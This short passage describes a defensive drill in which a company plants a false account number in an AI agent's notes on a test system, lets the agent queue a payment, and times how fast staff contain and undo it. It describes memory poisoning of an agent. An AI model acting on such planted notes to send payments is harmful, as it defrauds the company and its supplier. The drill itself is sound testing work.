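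A company can find out how well it can already contain and undo a payment fraud by rehearsing one on a test system. It would plant a false account number in the agent's notes, let the agent queue a payment, and time how long staff take to stop it, find every copy of the number and restore the supplier's record. Staff should do this without asking the agent whether recovery is possible.
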